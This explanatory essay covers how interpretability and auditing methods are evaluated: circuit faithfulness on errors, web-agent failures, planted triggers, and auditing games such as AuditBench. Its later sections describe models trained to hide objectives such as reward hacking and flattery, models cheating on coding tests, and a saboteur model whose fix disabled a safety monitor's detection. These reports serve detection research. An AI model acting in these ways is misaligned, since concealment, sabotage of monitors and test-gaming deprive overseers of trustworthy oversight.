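An attribution graph covers one prompt, whereas a circuit is supposed to explain how a model performs a whole task. Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the remaining parts behave like the full model. They often measure this with an average score on the task, which can hide disagreements on prompts the model gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on correct and wrong answers separately.

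For a prompt *x*, let *y*(*x*) be the correct answer, *M*(*x*) the model's answer and *C*(*x*) the circuit's.

- *Correct agreement* is the share of prompts with *M*(*x*) = *y*(*x*) for which *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*).
- *Error agreement* is the share of prompts with *M*(*x*) ≠ *y*(*x*) for which *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*).

The circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the model to count as agreeing on an error. A circuit that always answered correctly would have 100% correct agreement and 0% error agreement.

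The main task was to complete sentences such as "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The correct completion is the name that appears only once, Sara. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, chose the correct name for 99,116 of 100,000 test prompts. For the other 884, it chose the repeated name, the only other answer the test allowed.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues had worked out a circuit for this task by hand in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). It uses 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Some heads detect which name occurs twice, some reduce attention to that name, and "name movers" copy the other name to the output. Zhang and colleagues compared this circuit with circuits found by three automated methods. The table shows the results with everything outside each circuit set to an average value.

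| How researchers found the circuit | Size | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By hand | 26 heads | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 98.3% | 11.4% |

The circuit's low agreement with the model on errors is easy to overlook because errors are rare. The handmade circuit agrees with the model on about 98.8% of prompts but reproduces only about 134 of the model's 884 errors. It also gives the wrong name for roughly 500 prompts that the model gets right. So if someone used the circuit to predict which prompts the model would get wrong, only about one in five of those predictions would be correct.

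The lender's engineers could make a similar mistake if they found a circuit that compares income with repayments, showed that it reproduces nearly all of the model's correct decisions, and concluded that they understood the model. The empty box on the application form could affect decisions entirely through other parts of the model.

### Why the circuits miss errors

One possible reason is that the automated methods search for a circuit using examples that contain few errors. For the name task, only 135 of the 13,000 prompts produced errors. But a gap remained when Zhang and colleagues tested the Gemma 2 model on difficult science questions, even though it had answered 38% of the examples used in the search incorrectly. A circuit with 1% of the model's connections reproduced 80.3% of its correct choices and 54.4% of its wrong ones.

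They also increased the weight on errors to half of the total in one automated search on the name task. Average error agreement rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, but correct agreement fell from 98.7% to 91.0%, a large drop given that 99% of the model's answers are correct.

Another possible reason is that models tend to make mistakes when two answers have nearly equal scores, where a slight inaccuracy in the circuit can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers that had been equally close. This reversed the gap for Llama 3.1 on the difficult science questions. A circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of all correct answers but only 46.7% of the close ones, compared with 54.9% of the errors. On the name task, the handmade circuit still reproduced 94.9% of the close correct answers and only 14.8% of comparable errors.

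The gap also disappeared in some tests where the model predicted the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. One EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors and 65.6% of the correct answers, so low agreement on errors isn't inevitable.

A small gap may also mean that a circuit is bad at matching both the model's correct outputs and its errors. In the Python task, a different way of ablating the rest of the model reduced the gap for a handmade circuit from 41.3 to 8.2 percentage points, mainly because agreement on correct outputs fell from 77.1% to 47.2%.

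### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts of GPT-2 that caused the missing errors. Starting from the handmade circuit, they added attention heads at particular positions in the sentence and kept the 63 additions that recovered errors without losing many correct answers.

On 26,000 new prompts, the larger circuit reproduced 169 of the model's 225 errors (75.1%), compared with 32 (14.2%) for the original. Agreement on prompts the model answered correctly fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind never raised error agreement above 41.3%. Making the original circuit favour the repeated name raised error agreement to only 20.4%, so the larger circuit's improvement did not come only from a general tendency to answer wrongly.

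Some of the restored heads carry information about the object in the sentence, such as the bone. Zhang and colleagues replaced this information with what the heads would have carried if the object had been a snack. The circuit then gave the correct name in 107 of the 137 cases where it had newly reproduced the model's error. The object can apparently influence which name the model chooses, even though it is irrelevant to who receives it.

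This finding comes closer to describing a failure mode than anything in the original circuit, but Zhang and colleagues don't know which property of the object matters, so they can't tell a user which sentences to avoid. An overseer could use the finding to design a test that varies the objects in many sentences and counts the errors.

### Predicting a model's rule from its attention

A circuit can fail to predict errors even on prompts similar to those used to find it. Predicting how a model will behave on unfamiliar inputs should be harder, but Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) did so for a simple task in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to classify bracket sequences as valid or invalid, using data that fitted two different rules.

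| Sequence | Same number of each bracket? | Properly nested? | In the training data? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (()) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
|))) | No | No | Yes |
| ))(( | Yes | No | No |

A network that counts brackets and one that checks nesting give the same answers on all the familiar data, just as the strict and lax lending models do. All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on that data. On 1,000 sequences like the one in the last row, some models accepted every sequence and others rejected nearly all of them. Eighteen models used a third rule, accepting any sequence that began with an opening bracket. They followed this rule only on unfamiliar sequences, so ordinary testing would never have revealed it.

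Li and colleagues tried to predict which models would follow the nesting rule by examining their attention on familiar data. A sequence breaks the nesting rule wherever closing brackets outnumber opening ones, counting from the left. In some models, the amount of attention a head gave each position separated the positions that broke the rule from those that didn't. They called a head *hierarchical* if it did this for at least 80% of the relevant sequences.

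They then predicted that any model with a hierarchical head would mostly follow the nesting rule. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the rule, and 68% of all the models that mostly followed it had such a head. By Lee and colleagues' standards for interpretations, this is evidence of predictiveness, because the attention patterns came from familiar data and the test used unfamiliar data.

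Predicting from a model's training settings, such as its number of layers, is simpler than using hierarchical heads, and it did better in one comparison by Li and colleagues. They measured predictions by AUC (area under the curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule will score higher than one that doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The training settings had an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the heads. But for models trained with settings that were missing from the examples used to make the predictor, the AUC was only 0.54 for the training settings and 0.73 for the heads.

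### Why prediction and causal explanation can differ

To test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention equally over all earlier positions. Some hierarchical heads, which they call *violation-detecting*, always attend more to positions that break the rule. Models with these heads followed the rule less after this ablation, as expected.

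*Sign-matching* heads attend to the positions that break the rule when the final position also breaks it, and to the other positions when it doesn't. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule *more* after the ablation. Having these heads therefore tended to go with following the rule, even though the heads themselves made models follow it less.

This can happen because researchers predict a model's rule by comparing models with and without a certain head, but test what the head does by changing it within one model. A head can therefore be good evidence that a model has learned a rule, even if the head works against that rule. For example, training that leads a model to learn the nesting rule may also produce sign-matching heads as a side effect. Li and colleagues suggest this explanation and another, that the heads malfunction on unfamiliar data, but they haven't shown which is right.

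The reversal appeared when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar sequences. When they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar data instead, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. On unfamiliar data, a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar data consistently attended to positions that broke the rule.

Ablating attention by making it uniform lowered accuracy on familiar data by only 0.6% on average, but had large effects on the unfamiliar sequences.

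Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with 79 models that turned English statements into questions. An attention pattern again predicted which rule a model followed, but ablating the relevant heads made almost no difference. They describe the reversal in the bracket task only as proof that such cases exist.

A reliable warning sign may be useful for oversight even if it has no causal role, because an overseer who only has to decide whether to use a model on unfamiliar inputs just needs a correct prediction. An engineer who wants to change the model's behaviour needs to know the cause, since removing sign-matching heads could strengthen the rule they were trying to remove. The method also requires comparable models whose behaviour on unfamiliar inputs researchers already know. The lender has only one model and so has nothing to compare it with.

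### Web agents that invent page elements

In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a failure mode that arises in practical use of web agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on websites, for example by clicking links and filling in forms. At each step, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model, a list of the actions available on the page and told it to choose one.

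In 300 tasks on live websites, 32.6% of the agent's 2,071 actions were not on the list of available actions. For example, when asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website, the agent tried to type into a search box that wasn't on the list. Invented elements often had names like "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which described what the agent was trying to do but not anything on the page.

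Aghzal and colleagues trained probes to predict these invented actions from the model's activations. At the end of the prompt, the best probe had an AUC of 0.80, so it would rank a random invented action above a random valid one about 80% of the time. The activations therefore contain some information about the coming failure before the model writes anything.

They then used probes to steer the model towards valid actions. The most effective probe came from the point where the model was about to specify the page element. Steering with it corrected 85% of the invented actions but turned 7% of the valid actions into invented ones. Steering at the end of the prompt corrected only 41.5% of the invented actions and turned 10.8% of the valid ones into invented ones.

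If the better rates held for all 2,071 actions, steering would fix about 574 of the 675 invented actions and break about 98 of the 1,396 valid ones, reducing the share of invented actions from 32.6% to 9.6%. Judging by the percentages, the test set seems to have contained only about 40 invented actions, so the true correction rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower.

### A partial repair without a full explanation

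Steering reduced the failures but didn't show which parts of the model caused them. When Aghzal and colleagues changed specific attention heads and MLP layers instead, the best combination fixed only 8.9% of the invented actions and broke 2.4% of the valid ones. Disrupting single components made the model invent elements, but often as meaningless strings of characters rather than the plausible names it normally invented. The researchers conclude that the failure doesn't come from a few components that an engineer could find and repair.

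The relevant part of the input was also hard to identify. Corrupting the model's representation of the action list affected some choices, but in about half of the valid steps the agent had used the same element before and could recover its name from the record of earlier actions. An explanation that was correct for one step might therefore be wrong for the next, even when both choices were valid.

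Aghzal and colleagues also tried to create matched pairs of valid and invented actions by removing the agent's chosen action from the list. The agent invented an action in only 38% of these cases. In the next step, the two runs were often on different pages, which made their activations difficult to compare. Researchers who study the name task can avoid this problem by changing one name and keeping the rest of the sentence the same.

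The steering direction was partly specific to the prompt's format. Steering corrected 85.4% of the invented actions when the researchers presented the actions in JSON, a standard data format, but only 58.1% when they presented the same actions as a numbered list. With the numbered list, it still broke 7% of the valid actions. An organization that relied on this repair would have to retest it after even a minor change to the prompt. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not help explain the failure, because the features that best distinguished invented actions from valid ones mostly promoted unrelated words.

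A simple program can detect this failure after the model has chosen an action, by checking whether the action is on the list. Aghzal and colleagues identified the failures this way. For web agents, it would probably be easier to run this check and ask the model to try again than to steer its activations. Probes and steering may be more valuable for failures that no simple program can detect, but researchers would still need enough correctly labelled examples to train the probe.

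### The dispute over how much understanding to aim for

These experiments bear on a disagreement about what interpretability research should try to achieve. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that researchers should aim for something like a brain scan for AI models, which could reveal a wide range of problems. He set Anthropic a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027. He hoped that a deeper understanding would put limits on the errors a model could make, and said it could also help with decisions that lenders must legally explain, such as mortgage assessments. He therefore expected the same research to help both find where models fail and explain their individual outputs.

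Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made the opposite case a month later in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They argued that years of work had produced little of practical use, and that a large model may be too complex to explain in terms a person could understand. They recommended studying models from the top down, through patterns that extend across many neurons, much as scientists study the weather without following each molecule.

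The web-agent experiment partly supports their argument, because steering along one direction in the activations worked far better than editing individual components. But the steering lost effectiveness in a new format, which shows the risk of using a direction without knowing what it represents. Zhang and colleagues' study supports the more detailed approach, since restoring particular heads recovered most of the missing errors and revealed the influence of the object. However, GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, and the explanation still missed a quarter of the model's errors on a very simple task.

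Google DeepMind's interpretability team had also become less optimistic about complete explanations. In March 2025, it reported that simple probes detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders, and it reduced its work on the autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the team announced it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. Instead, it would choose problems that matter for safety, try simple methods first, and measure progress on concrete tasks.

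Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that understanding mechanisms can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is scheming or that it only appears to be. He compared this to finding a bug with a debugger, which shows the program's internal state, instead of adding print statements and guessing. He also argued that deep knowledge is more likely to remain useful for future models, which may be very different from current ones.

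Lindsey and colleagues had given a related reason for exploring a model without a fixed hypothesis. Researchers can often test a suspected mechanism with a simple probe, but thinking of the right mechanism may be the hardest part. In the name task, for example, few people would have thought to check whether the object affected which person received it. Anyone who had could have tested this by changing the object in ordinary prompts, without looking inside the model.

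The two approaches can coexist. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) includes both among six orientations in current research. It also lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of mechanistic interpretability. Measuring progress on concrete tasks gives some protection against this, but the protection depends on the task. GPT-2's 26-head circuit looks almost complete when the task is to choose the right name, but it fails about 85% of the time when the task is to reproduce the model's mistakes.

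## Experiments with planted faults

Nobody has a complete list of a real model's faults. If an investigator examines the lender's model and reports nothing wrong, the model may be sound, or the investigator may have missed something. When engineers plant a fault, they know what there is to find. They could train one copy to refuse everyone from a certain postcode, leave another copy unchanged, and give both to a team that doesn't know which is which. They could then count how often the team names the postcode, with and without a particular tool, and how often it reports a fault in the unchanged copy.

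### Randomisation checks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tried an early version of this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They compared the maps from a trained image classifier with maps from the same network after replacing its weights with random numbers. If a map hardly changes, it can't reveal anything the network has learned, including its faults. They also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but could only guess on new images, so their maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

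Plain gradient maps, which show how steeply the output changes with each pixel, passed both checks. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative values during the calculation, failed. Its maps barely changed however many layers the researchers randomised, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes in a picture without using a model.

Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several parts of the network, but they lost their pattern of positive and negative scores almost immediately. Someone who looked only at which regions a map highlighted could easily mistake it for an explanation of a working classifier.

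These results depend partly on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight check on pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, where only one determined the label. Guided Backprop passed this version. When a picture contains a single bird, almost any map will highlight it, so the maps from a random network and a trained one may be hard to tell apart. Passing the check shows only that a map depends on what the network learned, not that it would help anyone find a fault.

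### Known and unknown causes

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by planting faults in classifiers trained on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. They made an irrelevant signal in the training images predict one of the categories. For example, they pasted a hospital's tag onto every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty. The other signals were a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the signal to other images made the model choose the associated category more than 85% of the time.

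Someone who suspects the tag can examine explanations for X-rays that contain it, while others may see only explanations for X-rays without it. The researchers measured the similarity of maps on a scale where unrelated images score close to 0. They treated 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table gives their results for the hand X-rays.

| What they compared | Plain gradients | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
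| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty model's map of a tagged X-ray, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged X-ray, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and normal models' maps of an untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the faulty model relied on it. But they highlighted it only somewhat less when a sound model ignored it, so an investigator could raise a false alarm. Guided Backprop, which had failed the randomisation checks, highlighted the tag best and was also the most prone to false alarms.

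For untagged X-rays, two of the three methods gave quite different maps for the faulty and normal models. But an investigator with only one model couldn't make this comparison, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't highlight the tag. Similarly, a lender that saw explanations only for fully completed loan applications wouldn't learn what its model does with an empty box. No attribution method reliably detected the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

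They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Without explanations, the median rating for the faulty classifier was 4. Among participants who had not been warned about possible irrelevant signals, every kind of explanation lowered it to 3, which is still not a rejection. Among those who had been warned, only TCAV lowered it to 2. TCAV measures how much a classification depends on a concept the user specifies, so it can only test for signals the user already suspects.

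*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed a way to compare all types of explanation when the investigator doesn't know the signal, and concluded, more optimistically, that some types may be effective.

### Hidden triggers

A tool that works on existing data can reveal only the faults that those data set off. Casper, Li and colleagues therefore tested tools that construct new inputs in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023). They planted 12 triggers in a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Pasting a smiley emoji onto a picture made the model label it "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time. Giving a picture the texture of elephant skin always made the model label it "ice cream". If a photograph naturally contained a fork, the model labelled it "cicada" 30.8% of the time. The model's accuracy on clean images fell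 by only 2.9 percentage points, so an ordinary test would have given little sign of the faults.

In a preliminary test, the researchers gave 16 attribution methods images that already contained a trigger and checked whether the methods highlighted it. Most struggled to do better than an edge detector.

They then tested nine *feature synthesis* methods, which build or search for images that make the model give a chosen answer. An image that produces "cicada" might contain shapes that look like fork prongs. The researchers showed such images to 1,000 people and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, so random guesses would be right 12.5% of the time. None of the methods led people to the right trigger more than half the time on average, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of the whole picture. Showing people the images from all nine methods together gave the best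 result, although the improvement could have been due to chance.

Other methods produced images made to activate individual neurons inside the network. These helped less than images made to activate the output for the wrong answer, perhaps because the network recognises a trigger through many neurons at once.

This test was probably easier than real debugging. Participants chose from a list that included the right answer, whereas an investigator has to think of it. Planted triggers also tend to create unusually strong links between an input and an output, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge.

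### Explanations of untrained networks

Some interpretability tools produce explanations even when there is nothing to explain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, which made very many comparisons without correcting for chance, found regions of the salmon's brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. The paper collects similar results from interpretability research, where attribution methods, probes, sparse autoencoders and searches for circuits have all produced plausible explanations of random networks.

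The proposed remedy is to apply the same method to randomised copies of the network. If *B* is the number of copies and *k* is how many of them score at least as well as the trained network, then

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

Suppose a probe reads "self-employed" from the lender's model with 80% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. If probes on 30 of 100 random copies also reach 80%, then *p* = 31/101, or about 0.31, and the result is no evidence that the model learned anything about self-employment. A test with only 20 copies can reach the usual 5% threshold, because the smallest possible value of *p* is then 1/21, or about 0.048.

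In one experiment, researchers trained probes on the activations of BERT, an older language model, to tell whether a film review was positive. The probes did much better than guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from 100 copies with random weights at any layer. Words such as "awful" already carry the information, and some of it survives a pass through random layers. The test did find a difference when probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, where the last layers of a small trained model clearly did better than random ones.

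A harder problem is that several explanations can fit a trained network equally well. In the paper's minimal example, components A and B each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Ablating either component leaves the output unchanged, so the other looks like the whole mechanism. An engineer who repaired only that one would leave the fault in place. To find out that both matter, researchers also have to set each component to particular values and observe the output.

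Comparing a network with random copies can show that an explanation doesn't explain anything about the network. It can't show whether an explanation that passes this test will help an investigator find a fault. The experiments on language models tried to measure that.

### The auditing game and its automated players

In an *auditing game*, one team trains a model to have a hidden problem and other teams try to discover it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had a concealed goal of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how the training process scores its outputs. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of the four human teams found this goal. *AuditBench* also mentions a 2025 game run by Taylor and colleagues, in which investigators with only *black-box access* could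 not identify models that were deliberately underperforming. These investigators could send inputs and read outputs but could not look inside the model.

With four teams, one more or one fewer success would change the rate by 25 percentage points. Human players also can't repeat a game once they know the answer, and few people have the necessary expertise. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on AI agents that can play the same game many times. Its investigator agent could talk to the model, search the training data and use interpretability tools. In one case, it used these tools to hypothesize that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this with further tests.

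A single investigator found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It often fixed on an early hypothesis without considering others. When Anthropic ran many investigators in parallel and had another process combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If ten investigators worked independently, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 75% (1 − 0.87¹⁰), but an overseer would still have the difficult task of recognising the correct report.

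Anthropic found that using interpretability tools and searching the training data were key to winning. But Anthropic had used the same game while developing the agents, so their success rates may be too high. The agents also sometimes failed in ways that a person wouldn't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them may not help people equally.

### AuditBench

Testing tools on one model with one hidden goal gives limited evidence of how well they work. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, covering 14 hidden behaviours. Some were obvious, such as flattering the user in most conversations. Others appeared only in certain contexts, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations when a user asked for sources on AI safety.

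The researchers trained four models to show each behaviour, two on conversations that demonstrated it and two on documents that described it, such as reports of fictional evaluations. They also trained all the models not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker and a stronger form of training. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their summary of the project that, after the stronger form, models confessed on only about 1% to 2% of test prompts.

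The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them described it. The researchers tested 13 set-ups. In each one, they ran the agent 16 times on every model, for a total of 896 runs per set-up.

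Three of the black-box tools change how the agent samples text from a model. *Prefilling* makes the model begin its answer with words the agent chose. *User sampling* makes it write the user's next message instead of its own. *Text completion* gives it plain text to continue, without the conversation format. In the "scaffolded" versions, a helper model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time and returns all the results to the agent.

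| Tool | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| The three sampling tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The five *white-box* tools, which read or change a model's activations, helped on some models. They included sparse autoencoders and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. When the researchers used documents and the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stronger concealment training, the agent did slightly worse with these tools than by chatting alone.

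### Why the black-box tools did best

One reason is that the scaffolded tools could cover more prompts. With a single call to one, the agent could see how the model responded to a hundred different prompts, while the sparse autoencoder and activation oracle tools gave it results from the same 50 general prompts every time. If a behaviour appears only when somebody discusses a particular law, general prompts may not activate much that is relevant to it. So the experiment compared different amounts and kinds of input as well as different ways of examining a model.

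Another reason is how the researchers planted the faults. On models trained on documents, scaffolded text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time with the weaker concealment training and 82.6% with the stronger. These models had learned to continue documents about their own behaviour, which is what they do in text completion. Given the overall rate of 58.0%, the tool's average on models trained on conversations must have been about 31%. On conversation-trained models with the stronger concealment training, no tool improved on chatting alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. If Sheshadri and colleagues had planted every fault with documents, text completion would have looked like a nearly complete solution.

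White-box tools may also have performed poorly because they were not built well enough. In April 2026, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* reported a different method of steering towards honesty. On AuditBench's document-trained models, it raised the discovery rate to 83–91%, from 42–44% without steering. The original honesty steering had reached only 35–39%. The new method did about as well as scaffolded text completion on the same kind of model, but it is still unclear whether it would work on models trained on conversations.

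### From a tool's output to the right hypothesis

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their outputs contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the *tool-to-agent gap* and suggest three causes.

The agent often made little use of its tools. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available without a helper. Tools could also distract it. With Petri's transcripts, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with chat alone. But it found an exaggerated concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60, partly because it relied on the transcripts and explored less for itself. Steering models towards honesty sometimes made them report problems they didn't have, and the agent wasted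 effort investigating these.

Even when the agent had good evidence, it could fail to think of the right hypothesis. Some models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. A person who already knew the fault would see the connection at once, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. This is partly why tools look better when they are evaluated on their own, by a judge who knows the answer and only has to recognise the evidence.

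In the successful cases, the agent followed up a clue with tests on new inputs. Some models were unreasonably sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On one such model, the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two scaffolded black-box tools. The sparse autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy. These features only suggested a subject to ask about. The agent had to learn from its answers which side the model took and whether it treated other kinds of regulation the same way.

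User sampling helped in a similar way with models that gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the agent had such a model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies, which turned an odd detail in the invented messages into a description of when the model fails.

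An overseer would still need to know how often the failure occurs. Anthropic's 2025 project included a separate agent that took a description of a behaviour and built a test of how often a model showed it. In 88% of runs, the test distinguished models with the planted behaviour from models without it. Most of the unsuccessful runs involved a few behaviours that were subtle or rare.

### A blind audit with two sound models

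Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a small test that included sound models. Anthropic trained three versions of Claude to sabotage its own work, without training them to hide the sabotage, and added two benign versions. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher who normally audits models before release then had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs.

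The researcher classified all five models correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97% likely to be a saboteur and each benign model less than 50% likely. Random guessing would get all five right one time in 32, so this is moderately strong evidence. One benign model had also raised some suspicion by writing a clearly false report when its task was to monitor another system.

The automated agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained clear evidence against the other two, but the averages hid it. If 10 of 2,000 conversations score 9 for sabotage and the rest score 2, the average is 2.04, barely above that of a model that always scores 2. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations. In one, a model had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory, and its fix made the monitor's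 detection functions return nothing.

A single output can therefore be enough to show that a model has a serious fault, if the fault is as blatant as this one. Finding that output took a search over many inputs. By the 3/*n* rule, an auditor would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing sabotage that happens in 1% of them. The output alone also doesn't show how often the sabotage happens or under what conditions. Treutlein and colleagues had to run separate tests to show that the saboteurs mostly didn't sabotage work unrelated to Anthropic.

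They expect subtler or deliberately hidden sabotage to be harder to detect. In one respect their test was harder than a real audit, because even the benign models behaved worse than the Claude models Anthropic releases. All three saboteurs would have stood out against a released model's scores.

### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers typically plant a fault by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples, whereas a natural fault usually develops along with everything else a model learns. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow training changes a small, easily interpreted part of a model's activations. Interpretability tools might therefore do better on planted faults than on natural ones.

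The bias can also go the other way. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that planting a fault can damage a model so badly that tools stop working on it. Researchers call a model with a planted fault a "model organism", after the laboratory animals that biologists study. In one collection, the models followed a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car, and their developers had trained them to answer only yes or no. When an investigator asked one to explain its decision, it gave no reasons.

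Wang and colleagues took 80 of these car-buying models and planted the same rules again by a gentler method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The new versions kept more of the original model's general ability. The *logit lens*, a tool that translates a model's intermediate activations into words, tended to improve most at revealing the rule in the models that recovered the most ability. Across 19 models from another collection, the logit lens worked better on models that scored higher on a general knowledge test (rank correlation 0.76). These correlations don't prove that the loss of general ability caused the tool to fail, but they mean that a tool's failure on a planted fault may be due more to how the fault was planted than to the tool itself.

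To make planted faults more realistic, Wang and colleagues suggest averaging the weights of the faulty model with those of the original:

*W* = (1 − *q*) *W*₀ + *q* *W*₁

*W*₀ stands for the original weights and *W*₁ for the faulty ones. The fault is at full strength when *q* = 1 and absent when *q* = 0. Researchers can look for a value in between that keeps the fault while restoring most of the model's normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues also planted faults that a medical model might pick up from real data, such as diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women or choosing low doses for Asian patients.

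Sometimes a model barely shows the fault planted in it. In November 2026, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* screened 13 AuditBench models based on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model than the one in the main experiments. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model did. Only 7 passed, so an investigator who reported nothing wrong with one of the other six might have been largely right.

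*Would this change your answer?* says it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours will also help find natural ones. AuditBench gives some reason for doubt, since tools that worked well on models trained on documents often failed on models that had learned the same behaviours from conversations. A better test would take natural failures that researchers have already documented and check whether investigators who don't know about them can find them with the same tools.

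## Observed failures and how they are classified

Because planted faults may not resemble natural ones, other researchers study failures that nobody planned. They collect many of them, sort them into categories and count how often each occurs. Since 2025, much of this work has concerned *agents*, language models that carry out tasks in many steps with tools such as web browsers. Each run leaves a *trace*, a record of every message and action, which may be thousands of lines long.

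### Building a failure taxonomy

Most research groups follow roughly the same procedure.

1. They collect failed runs, ideally from several systems and kinds of task.
2. They read the runs and describe in their own words what went wrong, without a list of categories to choose from.
3. They group similar descriptions and write a definition for each group, with rules for borderline cases.
4. Several people label the same runs independently, using the definitions.
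5. The group measures how often the labels agree, discusses the disagreements, revises the definitions and labels again.
6. They stop when new runs no longer produce new categories, a point known as *saturation*.

An investigator at the lender might read the 160 wrong decisions about self-employed applicants and write "employment shown as 0 months" beside one and "box left blank" beside another. These notes would probably become one category, "empty field treated as zero". The definition would also have to cover an application with both an empty box and an income in a foreign currency.

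Annotators who agree on 80% of cases may or may not be doing well, because they would agree on some cases by guessing. Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

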